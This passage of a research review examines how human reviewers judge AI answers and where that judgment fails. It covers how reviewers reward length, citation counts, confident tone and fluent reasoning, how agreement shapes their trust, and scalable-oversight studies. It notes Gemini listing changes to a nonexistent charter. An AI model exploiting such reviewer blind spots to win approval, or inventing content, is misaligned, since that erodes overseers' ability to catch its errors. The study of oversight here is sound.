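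Feedback had not helped in the 2023 experiments. The results may differ because Milička and colleagues showed the passages in pairs, which makes contrasts easier to see. The dating and job profiles used in 2023 may also have contained fewer valid cues.

### Length, effort and references

Reviewers more often have to judge whether an answer is good, and they tend to give credit for the appearance of work. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) had three evaluators judge answers from several chatbots in three rounds. In the first round, the evaluators scored answers to ten questions on a long list of criteria. In the second, they judged answers to seven questions, mostly about everyday problems, and also answered questions about clarity and satisfaction. In the third, they only reported whether they saw errors in the answers to six questions designed to mislead the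 chatbots.

In every round, the evaluators tended to reward long, dense answers and large numbers of references, relevant or not. They also complained that some complete answers were too brief. In one case, they gave mostly high scores to a travel plan that cited no source for its timetable and allowed no spare time before a meeting. In another, the question asked about changes to a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Google's Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter but listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators objected.

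All three evaluators belonged to the research team, and the evidence consists mainly of the analysts' reading of the evaluators' scores and comments. It shows that even academics who know a study's purpose can fall into these habits, but not how common the habits are. It also can't show whether the evaluators relied more on length over time, because the questions and forms changed in every round.

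*Search Arena* (2025), a larger study, analyzed users' votes between answers from AI systems that search the web. Users preferred answers with more citations. Citations unrelated to the claim helped an answer almost as much as citations that supported it (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), while citations that contradicted it made no significant difference. Anthropic's early crowdworkers, who preferred replies with links that didn't work, seem to have used much the same rule.

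The number of references doesn't always matter much. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted an answer more if it had one citation than if it had none, but they didn't trust answers with five citations more than answers with one. They also trusted answers with random citations less, so they were paying some attention to content. In *OmniScientist* (2025), by contrast, AI-written literature reviews with many citations consistently beat more selective ones, even when the selective ones showed more depth. The kind of task may explain the difference. Readers expect a literature review to cover a lot of work, and when comparing two reviews they can see at once which one cites more.

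*SciArena* (2025), which describes a platform where researchers vote on answers to scientific questions, found that voters rewarded citations that supported a claim and marked down irrelevant ones. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of the platform's comparisons, controlling for the length and content of the answers. They found that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points.

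These effects are small, but they are the opposite of what counting references would produce. Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in a second, much smaller dataset of verdicts by PhD-level annotators, who also penalized answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. Both groups could open the cited sources and presumably knew enough about their subjects to recognize a citation that didn't belong. A reviewer who counts citations without checking whether they support the claims learns little about accuracy.

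### One impression in place of several scores

Many organizers try to prevent these habits by asking reviewers to score criteria such as accuracy, relevance and completeness separately. This works only if reviewers keep the criteria apart, and Oliveira and colleagues found that their evaluators often didn't. They commented on an answer's depth or consistency when asked about its correctness, and sometimes judged whether they agreed with it when asked about its relevance. Three evaluators scored the relevance of one answer about a journey. One gave it the lowest mark because it lacked a timetable, another made a similar complaint but gave it a middling mark, and the third gave it the highest mark without comment.

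In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed crowdworkers some answers that a model had written for a completely different request. The mismatch made the answers irrelevant but didn't change their factual accuracy, which the researchers told workers to judge regardless of the request. Workers correctly marked these answers down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them.

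The researchers suspect that workers formed a quick overall opinion that influenced every score. If so, separate scores may look like independent evidence when they all come from one impression. An organizer can check for this by inserting a few misplaced answers and seeing whether scores that should stay the same go down.

### A confident tone

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether confident wording makes people miss errors. They gave several models hidden instructions to answer either assertively, as if very knowledgeable, or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample themselves.

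Crowdworkers reported factual errors in the assertive answers 2.2% of the time, while the researchers found them 24.6% of the time. For the cautious answers, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%. The crowdworkers therefore reported errors about three times as often in the cautious answers as in the assertive ones, although the cautious answers were apparently about half as likely to contain them.

The researchers checked 300 answers across five styles, about 60 in each, so the difference in actual accuracy could be partly chance. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Crowdworkers missed too many errors in assertive answers for either chance or length to explain. These results don't show that hedging is a good sign, because hidden instructions set the tone, so it didn't reflect the model's knowledge. Hedging would give reviewers useful information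 if a model hedged only when it was likely to be wrong.

A newer experiment suggests that a confident tone works by discouraging people from looking for errors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants one moral scenario with a picture, an AI's verdict on it and the reasoning for the verdict. The researchers planted an error in some of the reasoning and varied the wording, using phrases like "it is evident that" in the confident versions and "perhaps" in the hedged ones. Compared with a neutral tone, confident wording reduced the odds that participants would report an error by almost 40%, but it had no detectable effect on how much they agreed with the verdict or said they trusted the system.

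Asking these participants whether the tone had made them more trusting would therefore have been uninformative. Their trust did closely track whether they agreed with the AI's conclusion (a correlation of 0.82). Those who agreed were also less likely to report errors in the reasoning. Judging reasoning by its conclusion makes some sense when the reviewer knows the right answer, since good reasoning usually leads to right conclusions. On a moral question, it mostly means that reviewers examine arguments for their own opinions less carefully.

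### Reasoning that reads well

Many AI models now write out pages of reasoning before they answer. A reviewer might naturally treat this reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer, and trust the answer if the account makes sense.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in such reasoning affected what the model wrote later. They took two models' reasoning about simple math problems and deleted one sentence at a time. After each deletion, they had the model rewrite a chosen later sentence with randomness turned off. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as having affected it. They then showed 80 participants the original reasoning and asked which of four earlier sentences had affected the later one, when only one of the four had.

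In one problem, a man called James runs 60-meter sprints. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Most readers would probably look for an earlier sentence that mentions the distance. One of the choices did, but deleting it made no difference.

Across 50 questions, participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The highest individual score was 48%. Participants with a scientific background did no better, nor did frequent AI users, and spending longer on a question didn't help. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only 40% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42%). Participants did better with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than with reasoning from Qwen3 (20.9%), where they did slightly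 worse than guessing.

Participants arguably gave sensible answers to an odd question. The problem itself also stated the distance, so the model still had it after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeated it. A participant who chose that sentence had followed the argument correctly and misjudged only how the model used the text. The experiment shows that a reviewer who reads the reasoning to find out what the answer depended on, such as whether the model relied on a document it should have ignored, is probably guessing. It doesn't show that people can't check reasoning, since a reviewer can still redo the arithmetic.

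Readers also seem to take the wrong things as warnings. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display reasoning, most participants linked their trust to how well they could follow the reasoning, and some became more doubtful when they saw repeated self-checks and hesitations. In the sprint problem, the sentence that made a difference looked like one of these hesitations.

Reasoning can still help people judge whether an answer is right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates science and math problems that were too hard for most of them, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw only the answer and others also saw the model's reasoning. Their paper calls the reasoning "persuasive but not informative", but its own figures suggest something more interesting:

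| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Answer and reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Seeing the reasoning made participants much more willing to accept correct answers but hardly changed how often they accepted wrong ones, so it is an improvement, but not for a reviewer whose main job is to catch errors. When participants saw arguments on both sides, their overall accuracy was the same, but they accepted fewer wrong answers. Each group had only 25 people, who judged eight answers each, so any of these differences could shrink in a larger study.

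People reading for errors also notice wrong statements much more easily than missing ones. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, 69% of participants reported an error when the reasoning contradicted itself, and 66% did when it included an invented detail. Only 39% reported one when the researchers had removed an important step, and 15.5% reported an error in reasoning that had none. When the researchers examined the ordinary reasoning of six models, missing steps were the most common fault. Smooth reasoning is therefore weak evidence that nothing important is missing, and a reviewer would do better to list the necessary steps first and then look for each one.

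### When each cue is worth using

The table below combines these findings. Some entries rest on a single experiment, and the ones about style could change with the next model.

| Cue | Why it seems sensible | When it is valid | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, personal or informal wording | People write about their lives and use contractions | Only while a particular model avoids this style | When a model writes informally or a developer has tuned it to sound human |
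| Particular overused words | Each model has verbal habits | When the reviewer knows that model's habits from labeled examples | When the model changes, or when a human author likes the same words |
| Grammatical errors | Careless writing suggests a poor machine | As a weak sign of a human author | As a sign of AI, which tends to make fewer such errors |
| Repetition or nonsense | Both are faults in themselves | For judging quality, and for spotting the older models in the 2023 experiments | When an answer is fluent and wrong |
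| Length and visible effort | Thorough work takes space | When the task needs detail and the reviewer checks that the detail is relevant | When the extra text is padding or speculation |
| Number of references | Careful authors cite sources | When having no source at all is more common among faulty answers | When the references are irrelevant, invented or there for show |
| References that support the claims | The reader can verify the answer | When the reviewer opens them or knows the literature | When the reviewer assumes support from a plausible title |
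| Confident tone | Knowledgeable people tend to sound sure | Only if tests show that the model's confidence matches its accuracy | When training or instructions set the tone |
| A conclusion the reviewer agrees with | Good reasoning usually leads to right conclusions | When the reviewer independently knows the answer | On matters of opinion, or when a right answer comes with faulty reasoning |
| Reasoning that is easy to follow | It looks like an account of how the model got there | For checking individual steps, and to some extent for recognizing correct answers | For finding missing steps or working out what the answer depended on |

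## How reviewers decide when to trust the model

Besides judging a single answer by its length, tone and references, reviewers form opinions about the system behind it, such as "This model is good at contracts" or "It gets dates wrong." These opinions affect how closely they read the next answer and whether they check it. Researchers use "reliance" to mean how far a person follows an AI's answer, and "over-reliance" to mean following it when it is wrong.

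Few reviewers have accuracy figures for the model on their own kind of work, so they judge it from whatever they happen to notice. A reviewer who forms a mistaken rule this way can let through a whole category of errors.

### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

A reviewer who is sure of an answer can check whether the model agrees. If it keeps agreeing, trusting it on harder questions seems sensible. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people follow this rule. They asked 301 crowdworkers to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. For each case, participants read 22 facts about the pair, made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and then made a final prediction. They never learned which predictions were right.

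Lu and Yin chose the first 20 cases from those where people in a pilot study had felt sure and mostly given the same answer. That common answer was right in 14 cases and wrong in 6. They then randomly assigned each participant to one of three models, which agreed with the common answer to different degrees but were equally accurate:

| Model | Agreed with the common answer | Repeated people's errors | Was wrong where people were right | Correct overall |
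|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 20 of 20 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 14 | 14 of 20 |
| Medium agreement | 14 of 20 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 14 | 14 of 20 |
| Low agreement | 8 of 20 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 14 | 14 of 20 |

All three models gave identical predictions on ten more cases, this time ones that people felt unsure about. When participants' first prediction differed from the model's, those with the high-agreement model switched to its answer more often than those with the low-agreement model, a moderate effect of 0.49 standard deviations. Agreement tended to raise reliance whether the model was right or wrong about the new case. Participants also considered the high-agreement model more accurate and competent.

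In a sense, they trusted the wrong model, because the low-agreement model was potentially more useful. It was right in all six cases that most people got wrong, so someone who always knew whether to believe their own answer or the model's could have scored 100%. With the high-agreement model, the two answers were always the same, so the best possible score was 70%.

Agreement does contain some information about accuracy. Suppose a reviewer is right on a share p of two-choice questions and the model on a share m, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

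agreement = pm + (1 − p)(1 − m).

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time will agree 66% of the time with a model that is right 70% of the time, and 82% of the time with one that is right 90% of the time. That difference is large enough to be useful. For a reviewer who is right only 60% of the time, the agreement rates are 54% and 58%, a difference too small to notice in ordinary work. A reviewer who is guessing will agree half the time with any model, however accurate.

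The formula holds only when errors are independent. In the speed-dating experiment, the common answer and the model were each right 70% of the time, so independent errors would have produced 58% agreement. Lu and Yin instead used agreement levels of 40% and 100%, the lowest and highest possible at that accuracy. Shared errors are a danger in review work because a model trained on reviewers' verdicts can learn their mistakes and agree with them for that reason.

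Telling people how accurate the model was largely removed the effect of agreement. In a second experiment, 466 new participants learned after the first 20 cases that their model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Participants with the 80% model then relied on it more than those with the 50% model did, and agreement no longer had a significant overall effect. Within the 80% group, those who had agreed with the model less seemed to rely on it more, though chance could explain that difference. Lu and Yin suggest that these people had begun to doubt their own predictions.

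A single accuracy figure can evidently help reviewers a lot, but it has to come from the kind of case they are judging. Participants learned the model's accuracy on cases that people found clear, then used it to decide about cases they found unclear. A model could easily be much more accurate on one kind than the other.

In a third experiment, Lu and Yin tested whether it matters how sure people are when they agree or disagree with the model. Confident disagreements reduced reliance among participants who had mostly agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about. They made no detectable difference among those who had mostly agreed with it on cases they felt unsure about. This result is less secure than the first two because Lu and Yin had to leave out about a quarter of the participants to make the groups comparable. If it holds for review work, reviewers who feel unsure about most cases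 may ignore the model's errors on the few points they know, even though those errors are the best warning they get.

The agreement rule is reasonable for reviewers who are nearly always right when they feel sure and whose errors differ from the model's. Even then, it mainly shows how reliable the model is on the kind of case where they compared answers. The rule is a poor way to choose a model for a second opinion, because a second opinion can change a verdict only when it differs from the first.

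### Expecting the model to find the same things hard

Someone who watches an accountant solve a difficult tax problem can safely assume that the accountant can also add up a column of figures. Human abilities tend to go together in ways people roughly know. AI abilities can be much more uneven. A model may fail at a task most people find easy and succeed at one that few people can do. Researchers call this unevenness a "jagged frontier".

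Early evidence suggests that people expect AI to be more consistent across subjects than it is. In January 2023, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues had 203 crowdworkers answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and math (*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*). After each set of 12 questions, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either a person or an AI. Without feedback, they put the AI 3.0 questions above themselves on average, and the other person 0.8 above. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less between types of question than a person's. Feedback brought the estimates closer together, but even after 15 rounds participants estimated an accurate AI's score to be about 0.6 questions higher than a similarly accurate person's.

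ChatGPT had been out for about two months at the time, so the size of that gap is mostly of historical interest. The expectation of similar performance across subjects matters more here, because a reviewer may check a model's work on one subject and assume it is about as good on the next.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people use a model's answers to some questions to predict how it will do on others. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, which is sensible when the questions are unrelated. When they did, the changes were regular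 enough for a computer program to predict from the text of the questions.

These habits can make a better model perform worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The second model is therefore at least as good as the first on every question. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. The user sees the first model's limits and gives it only the arithmetic, and it gets all 100 right. After seeing the second model do multivariable calculus, the user assumes it can do the easier kind too and gives it all 300 questions. It gets 200 right, so a third of its answers are wrong.

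Vafa and colleagues then used their predictions of people's beliefs to compare real models. When mistakes had minor consequences, larger models performed better on the questions people would choose to give them. When mistakes had serious consequences, the largest models could do worse, because a short interaction left people overconfident about the models' abilities. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and the comparison relies on predicted beliefs after very brief exposure to a model. A reviewer who has worked with one model for months may know its weak spots much better, if someone has pointed out its errors.

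Experience alone may not teach people when to trust a model. In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), Dreyfuss and Raux gave people math tasks on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard humans found them. Participants still used human difficulty to predict its performance, and they kept their mistaken beliefs even after seeing many results. Depending on what they saw, they could use the AI too much or too little. They overused it less when the researchers made it seem less human. In a separate field experiment with a parenting-advice chatbot, potential users reacted to how human its errors looked.

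*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), a preregistered experiment by Anthis, Cha and colleagues, found little sign that silly mistakes reduce trust in a model more than understandable ones, although this reasoning implies they should. The researchers showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram.

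More errors led to lower bids, with averages of 27, 24 and 21 cents. But the average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. This differs from the results of Dreyfuss and Raux, and from a 2022 study by Andrea Papenmeier and colleagues in which people judged a program less accurate if it failed on items described as easy.

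The findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier studies measured what people believed and this one measured what they would pay. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants how useful they expected AI to be, errors on easy diagrams lowered their expectations more than errors on hard ones. Among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, five errors on easy diagrams also led to lower bids than five on hard ones, although the researchers had not predicted this. They suggest that people can accept strange errors if the pattern is clear, just as everyone accepts that a calculator cannot write a letter. In this study, every participant could see that the tool failed on simple diagrams.

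The bids also fell by only 6 cents as the error rate rose. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the rate shown should have bid about 45, 35 or 25 cents, a fall of 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and had seen only ten attempts, so some caution was justified. Still, showing reviewers a few failures may not make them proportionately more careful.

People also expect AI to share their preferences. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to make economic choices, such as ones about risk and sharing money, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals' predictions also leaned toward their own choices, and the researchers found no evidence that experience with AI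 reduced this. A cautious reviewer may therefore assume that an AI-written investment plan is cautious too, and not check how much risk it involves.

He and colleagues show mathematically that this error, too, can leave a user worse off when the AI improves. In their model, the harm from handing over a decision is the square of the distance between the AI's choice and the one the user would want. Suppose a user thinks this distance is half what it really is, and deciding alone takes effort equivalent to a loss of 4. If the real distance is 5, the user thinks it is 2.5, expects to lose 6.25 by handing over the decision, and so decides alone and loses 4. If the developer then reduces the real distance to 3, the user expects to lose only 2.25, hands over the decision and loses 9.

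The risk of using human difficulty as a guide depends on where the errors are. In the invented example from the first section, 40 of a week's 200 answers are faulty. Suppose a reviewer considers half of the 200 answers easy and only skims them. If 35 of the errors are in the hard answers, the reviewer saves a lot of time and could miss up to 5 errors by skimming. If the errors are spread evenly, the reviewer could miss up to 20. An organizer can find out which case is closer to the truth by checking a random sample of the answers that reviewers skimmed.

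### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Some reviewers judge an answer themselves if they know the subject and accept the model's answer if they don't, without relying on a general opinion of the model. This division of labor can make a person and a model more accurate together than either is alone.

Suppose a reviewer knows enough to answer 40% of a set of two-choice questions, with 95% accuracy, and can only guess at the rest. Working alone, the reviewer would get 68% right. A model that is right on 75% of every kind of question would get 75%. If the reviewer uses the model's answer whenever they don't know, the pair gets

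0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 75% = 83%.

The reviewer has not evaluated a single answer by the model, even though the result looks like successful supervision. The whole gain comes from what the reviewer already knew, and every error in the other 60% of the questions gets through. The gain disappears as models improve. If the model is right 95% of the time, so is the pair, and if the model is any better, the reviewer makes the result worse.

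In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suspected that this rule explained an encouraging result in scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people judge AI work they could not check unaided. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a chatbot did better on difficult questions than the chatbot alone or people without it. Bowman's team thought good questioning, such as asking for specific facts and cross-examining the model, had helped.

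If so, participants who questioned the model more should have done at least as well as those who questioned it less. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that on questions of factual knowledge, participants who reached the right answer had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who reached the wrong one (5.6). In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In both datasets, people who sent more than one message were less likely to be right. The researchers found no such relationship on questions about a text.

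This is consistent with people answering at once when they know the answer and consulting the model when they don't, but it doesn't prove that they do so. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more errors, whatever strategy people use. Recchia and colleagues claim only that selective deference may explain part of the earlier gain.

They then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help little. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability for each answer and were right 55% of the time. Participants then questioned a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. The instructions included the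 questioning techniques from Bowman's study, such as restarting the conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself.

After a median of about seven minutes per question, participants were right 71% of the time. This was a large improvement on 55%, but lower than the 75% they would have scored by accepting all of the model's original answers. The average probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. It rose less when the answer was wrong, so their questioning had some value.

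Participants introduced more errors than they corrected. The model had answered one of each participant's questions wrongly, 192 in all, and participants got 72 of these right. But their overall score of 71% means that they also got about 100 of the other 576 questions wrong, even though the model's original answers to those were right.

Not all of the 72 successes came from good questioning. In 20 of them, the chatbot gave the right answer and didn't contradict itself later. In 40, participants got it to contradict itself, or worked out the answer by combining its responses to different questions. That takes skill, but looking for contradictions won't expose a model that is consistently wrong. The few remaining successes included cases where participants seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, and cases where they learned nothing useful.

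Half of the participants read an argument by the model for each of the two answers before they began questioning the model. Reading both arguments made them move less toward the model's original answer, by an average of 1.07 log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), compared with 1.60 for the others. For someone who starts at 50%, the smaller shift leads to a probability of 74% and the larger to 83%. When the model was wrong, participants who had read both arguments were right more often, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

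The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, and they led to worse Brier scores (0.376 against 0.329). A Brier score measures the squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. The scores were probably worse because the model was right three times out of four, which gave an advantage to people who trusted it confidently. With a less accurate model, the group that saw the arguments, which was more reserved, might have had the better score. The later section on correcting reviewers' rules covers evidence on other ways of presenting an AI's answer.

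### When research makes a wrong answer more convincing

Participants in the first study had little chance to catch errors, because they had only seven minutes with a chatbot and no outside sources. Recchia and colleagues gave people a better chance in a second study. They hired 106 freelancers who had already done similar work conscientiously and paid them $17.50 for each of 48 questions on much the same subjects. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read an answer by GPT-4, and revised the probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final probability. Participants knew that most but not all of GPT-4's answers were right. The actual share was 75%, as in the first study.

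Half of the participants also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4 itself. The lists didn't help, as participants who had them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. In the first of two rounds, people with lists did slightly but significantly worse (72% against 74%). In the second, smaller round, where everyone earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer, the researchers found no difference. Subject experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested points would lead a nonexpert in a useful direction, so better lists might have helped.

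More worryingly, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in the round with bonuses for accuracy. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, so someone who checks three statements and finds them correct may feel they have verified the conclusion, even though the error is in a fourth.

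The results don't show how much of this was bias. Some sources may have been misleading or too technical for nonexperts, and even an impartial reader could have drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Research had some value, since participants moved toward GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. But even with 20 minutes of checking per question, far more than most reviewers get, the group was no more accurate than the model alone.

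Results from a small comparison group suggest that seeing the answer first may have held some people back. Ten people researched the same questions without any AI answer and were right an average of 73% of the time. Their scores varied much more than those in the main study. Two of them got 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main study, and two got only 50% and 58%. The researchers added this group outside the randomized experiment, and ten people are far too few to be conclusive. If the pattern is real, seeing an AI answer moves both weak and strong researchers toward the model's own score. That would help the weak ones, but showing strong researchers the answer before they start may waste their ability.

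Most reviewers have to see the model's output, because it is what they are judging. Recchia and colleagues add that people can be biased even without seeing an answer if they can guess what the model would say. For example, a reviewer who has just approved 30 answers in a row has a fair idea of what to expect from the next one.

Whether deferring is reasonable depends on the reviewer's aim. If the aim is to get as many right answers as possible, someone who knows less than the model should usually accept its answer, and most participants in these studies would have lost little by doing so. If the aim is to catch the model's errors, deferring defeats the purpose. In the first study, accepting everything would have been more accurate but would have caught none of the 192 errors, whereas the participants caught 72 while rejecting about 100 good answers. Their efforts were worthwhile if releasing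 a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, not counting the time they spent. For medical or legal advice, the harm could easily be far greater than that.

Organizers should also ask reviewers to mark the answers they accepted without being able to judge them. An unmarked acceptance counts the model's answer a second time, as if the reviewer had independently confirmed it. If it goes into training data, it rewards the model for an answer that nobody checked.

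### Setting the AI's answer aside

Experts often do the opposite and leave the AI out of their decision. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital that used AI tools to help detect breast cancer, detect lung cancer and estimate children's bone age. The tools' results often differed from a radiologist's first judgment and came without explanation. This left the radiologists less certain than before, and they had to decide case by case how to respond.

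In two of the departments, radiologists generally didn't use the AI's results in their final judgments. Radiologists in the third used them consistently, and made an effort to work out how the AI's result might relate to what they had seen themselves, a practice that Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation". The more successful participants in Recchia's first study did something similar with the chatbot, but the radiologists had real expertise and a tool that couldn't answer questions.

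This field study examined how professionals at one hospital work with opaque tools. It doesn't establish which department's use of its tool was best for making correct diagnoses. A specialist who is responsible for the patient and has no evidence of how well the tool performs on similar cases can reasonably ignore an unexplained result. This also saves time, since a radiologist who has to reconstruct the reasons for every unexpected result may take longer with the AI than without it.

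A radiologist who applies the agreement rule to each case, accepting the AI's result when it matches their own and dismissing it when it doesn't, will make the same diagnoses as before, only with more confidence. Even an excellent tool is useless when used this way. To find out whether radiologists were right to dismiss the AI's results, a hospital would have to follow up the cases where they and the AI disagreed, because the cases where they agreed can't show which was more accurate.

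## Working out which rule a reviewer is using

A reviewer who rejects unsourced answers produces a different pattern of verdicts from one who rejects long answers. Policy capturing uses such patterns to estimate how much each cue matters to a reviewer. For decades, psychologists have used it and similar methods to study physicians, loan officers and other people who make many similar judgments. For review work, the procedure has seven steps:

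1. List the cues that might affect the verdict.
2. Assemble outputs in which those cues vary independently of one another.
3. Collect each reviewer's verdicts on them, as part of ordinary work.
4. Fit a statistical model that predicts each reviewer's verdicts from the cues.
5. Test the model on other verdicts by the same reviewer.
6. Compare the cue weights with the cues' validity.
7. Confirm the most important weights with pairs of outputs that differ in one cue only.

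Analysts can detect a rule only if its cue is on their list of cues to test. They can draw up the list by asking reviewers or by using software to search the verdicts for patterns, and preferably by doing both.

### Asking reviewers for their rules

It is easy to ask reviewers which rule they use, but they may not know. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. They believed that people explain their choices mostly by relying on general theories about what ought to matter, so the explanations are right only when the theories happen to be right. A reviewer who favors long answers might sincerely say "I look for thorough answers," because thoroughness is a good reason to prefer an answer.

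Newer evidence suggests that people can report how they make choices more accurately than earlier work indicated. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared the weights people said they gave each attribute of the options with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies, higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. Between a third and a half of participants also described their method of choosing completely correctly, two to three times as many as expected by chance. These were controlled experiments with a known set of attributes. Someone reading an AI answer has to work out what the attributes are, which probably makes accurate reporting harder.

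*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment much closer to review work. Fifty people chose the better of two AI answers, and in 200 trials the researchers secretly swapped the chosen answer with the rejected one. Some participants didn't notice and explained a choice they hadn't made. But some of those who reported no swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so an explanation can partly reflect the real reason even when the person giving it hasn't noticed the swap.

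The most detailed comparison of what people say they value and what they reward comes from PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. Participants first rated how important qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity were to them in AI answers. They then held conversations, usually about six each. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 29,347 of these ratings by 1,396 people. The analysis compared answers to the same message and adjusted for which of 21 models had written each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

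| Feature of the answer | Change in rating for an increase of one standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 points |
| Relevance to the message | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Cautious phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

The survey had no questions about length, lists or refusals, yet length had the largest weight. The median answer was only 57 words long, so many of the longer answers may have contained more content rather than padding. The weights are also modest compared with the typical 52-point gap between the best and worst answers in a conversation.

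Chen and colleagues then examined whether people who said they valued a quality gave higher ratings to answers that had it. The result depended on how they measured the quality. When they measured it from the text, for example by counting numbers and capitalized words as a sign of factual content, stated priorities made no detectable difference (0.09 points on average, 95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25). When they used other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the answer, people favored models that others considered strong on the qualities they themselves had said they valued (0.93 points). This effect disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality.

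Participants therefore seem to have told the truth about what they wanted, but their statements didn't show which features of a text made it look factual or helpful to them. The text measures were crude, and the count of numbers and capitalized words barely correlated with how factual people thought an answer was. Length correlated more strongly. A reviewer can sincerely care about accuracy and still reward length, because longer answers look more informative.

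Many review forms have reviewers give a reason after each verdict, and these reasons have the same limitation. When PRISM participants said they chose an answer because it was factual, they usually also rated it as factual (a standardized association of 0.55). But their reasons were almost unrelated to the measured features of the text (0.03 for the matching feature and 0.05 for length). An organizer can learn from such reasons how an answer struck the reviewer, but not which features of the text created that impression.

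Concrete comments were more useful. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. This held even when the analysis used only requests from earlier conversations. The estimate is rough because the software used to search the comments found only about a fifth of these requests. Still, "Would you have preferred this answer shorter?" looks like a better question than "How much do you value concision?", and Chen and colleagues recommend testing questions of that kind.

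### Letting software suggest the cues

Reviewers can't name cues they use without noticing, and analysts tend to test cues already well known from earlier studies. Two groups of researchers have used language models to find other cues.

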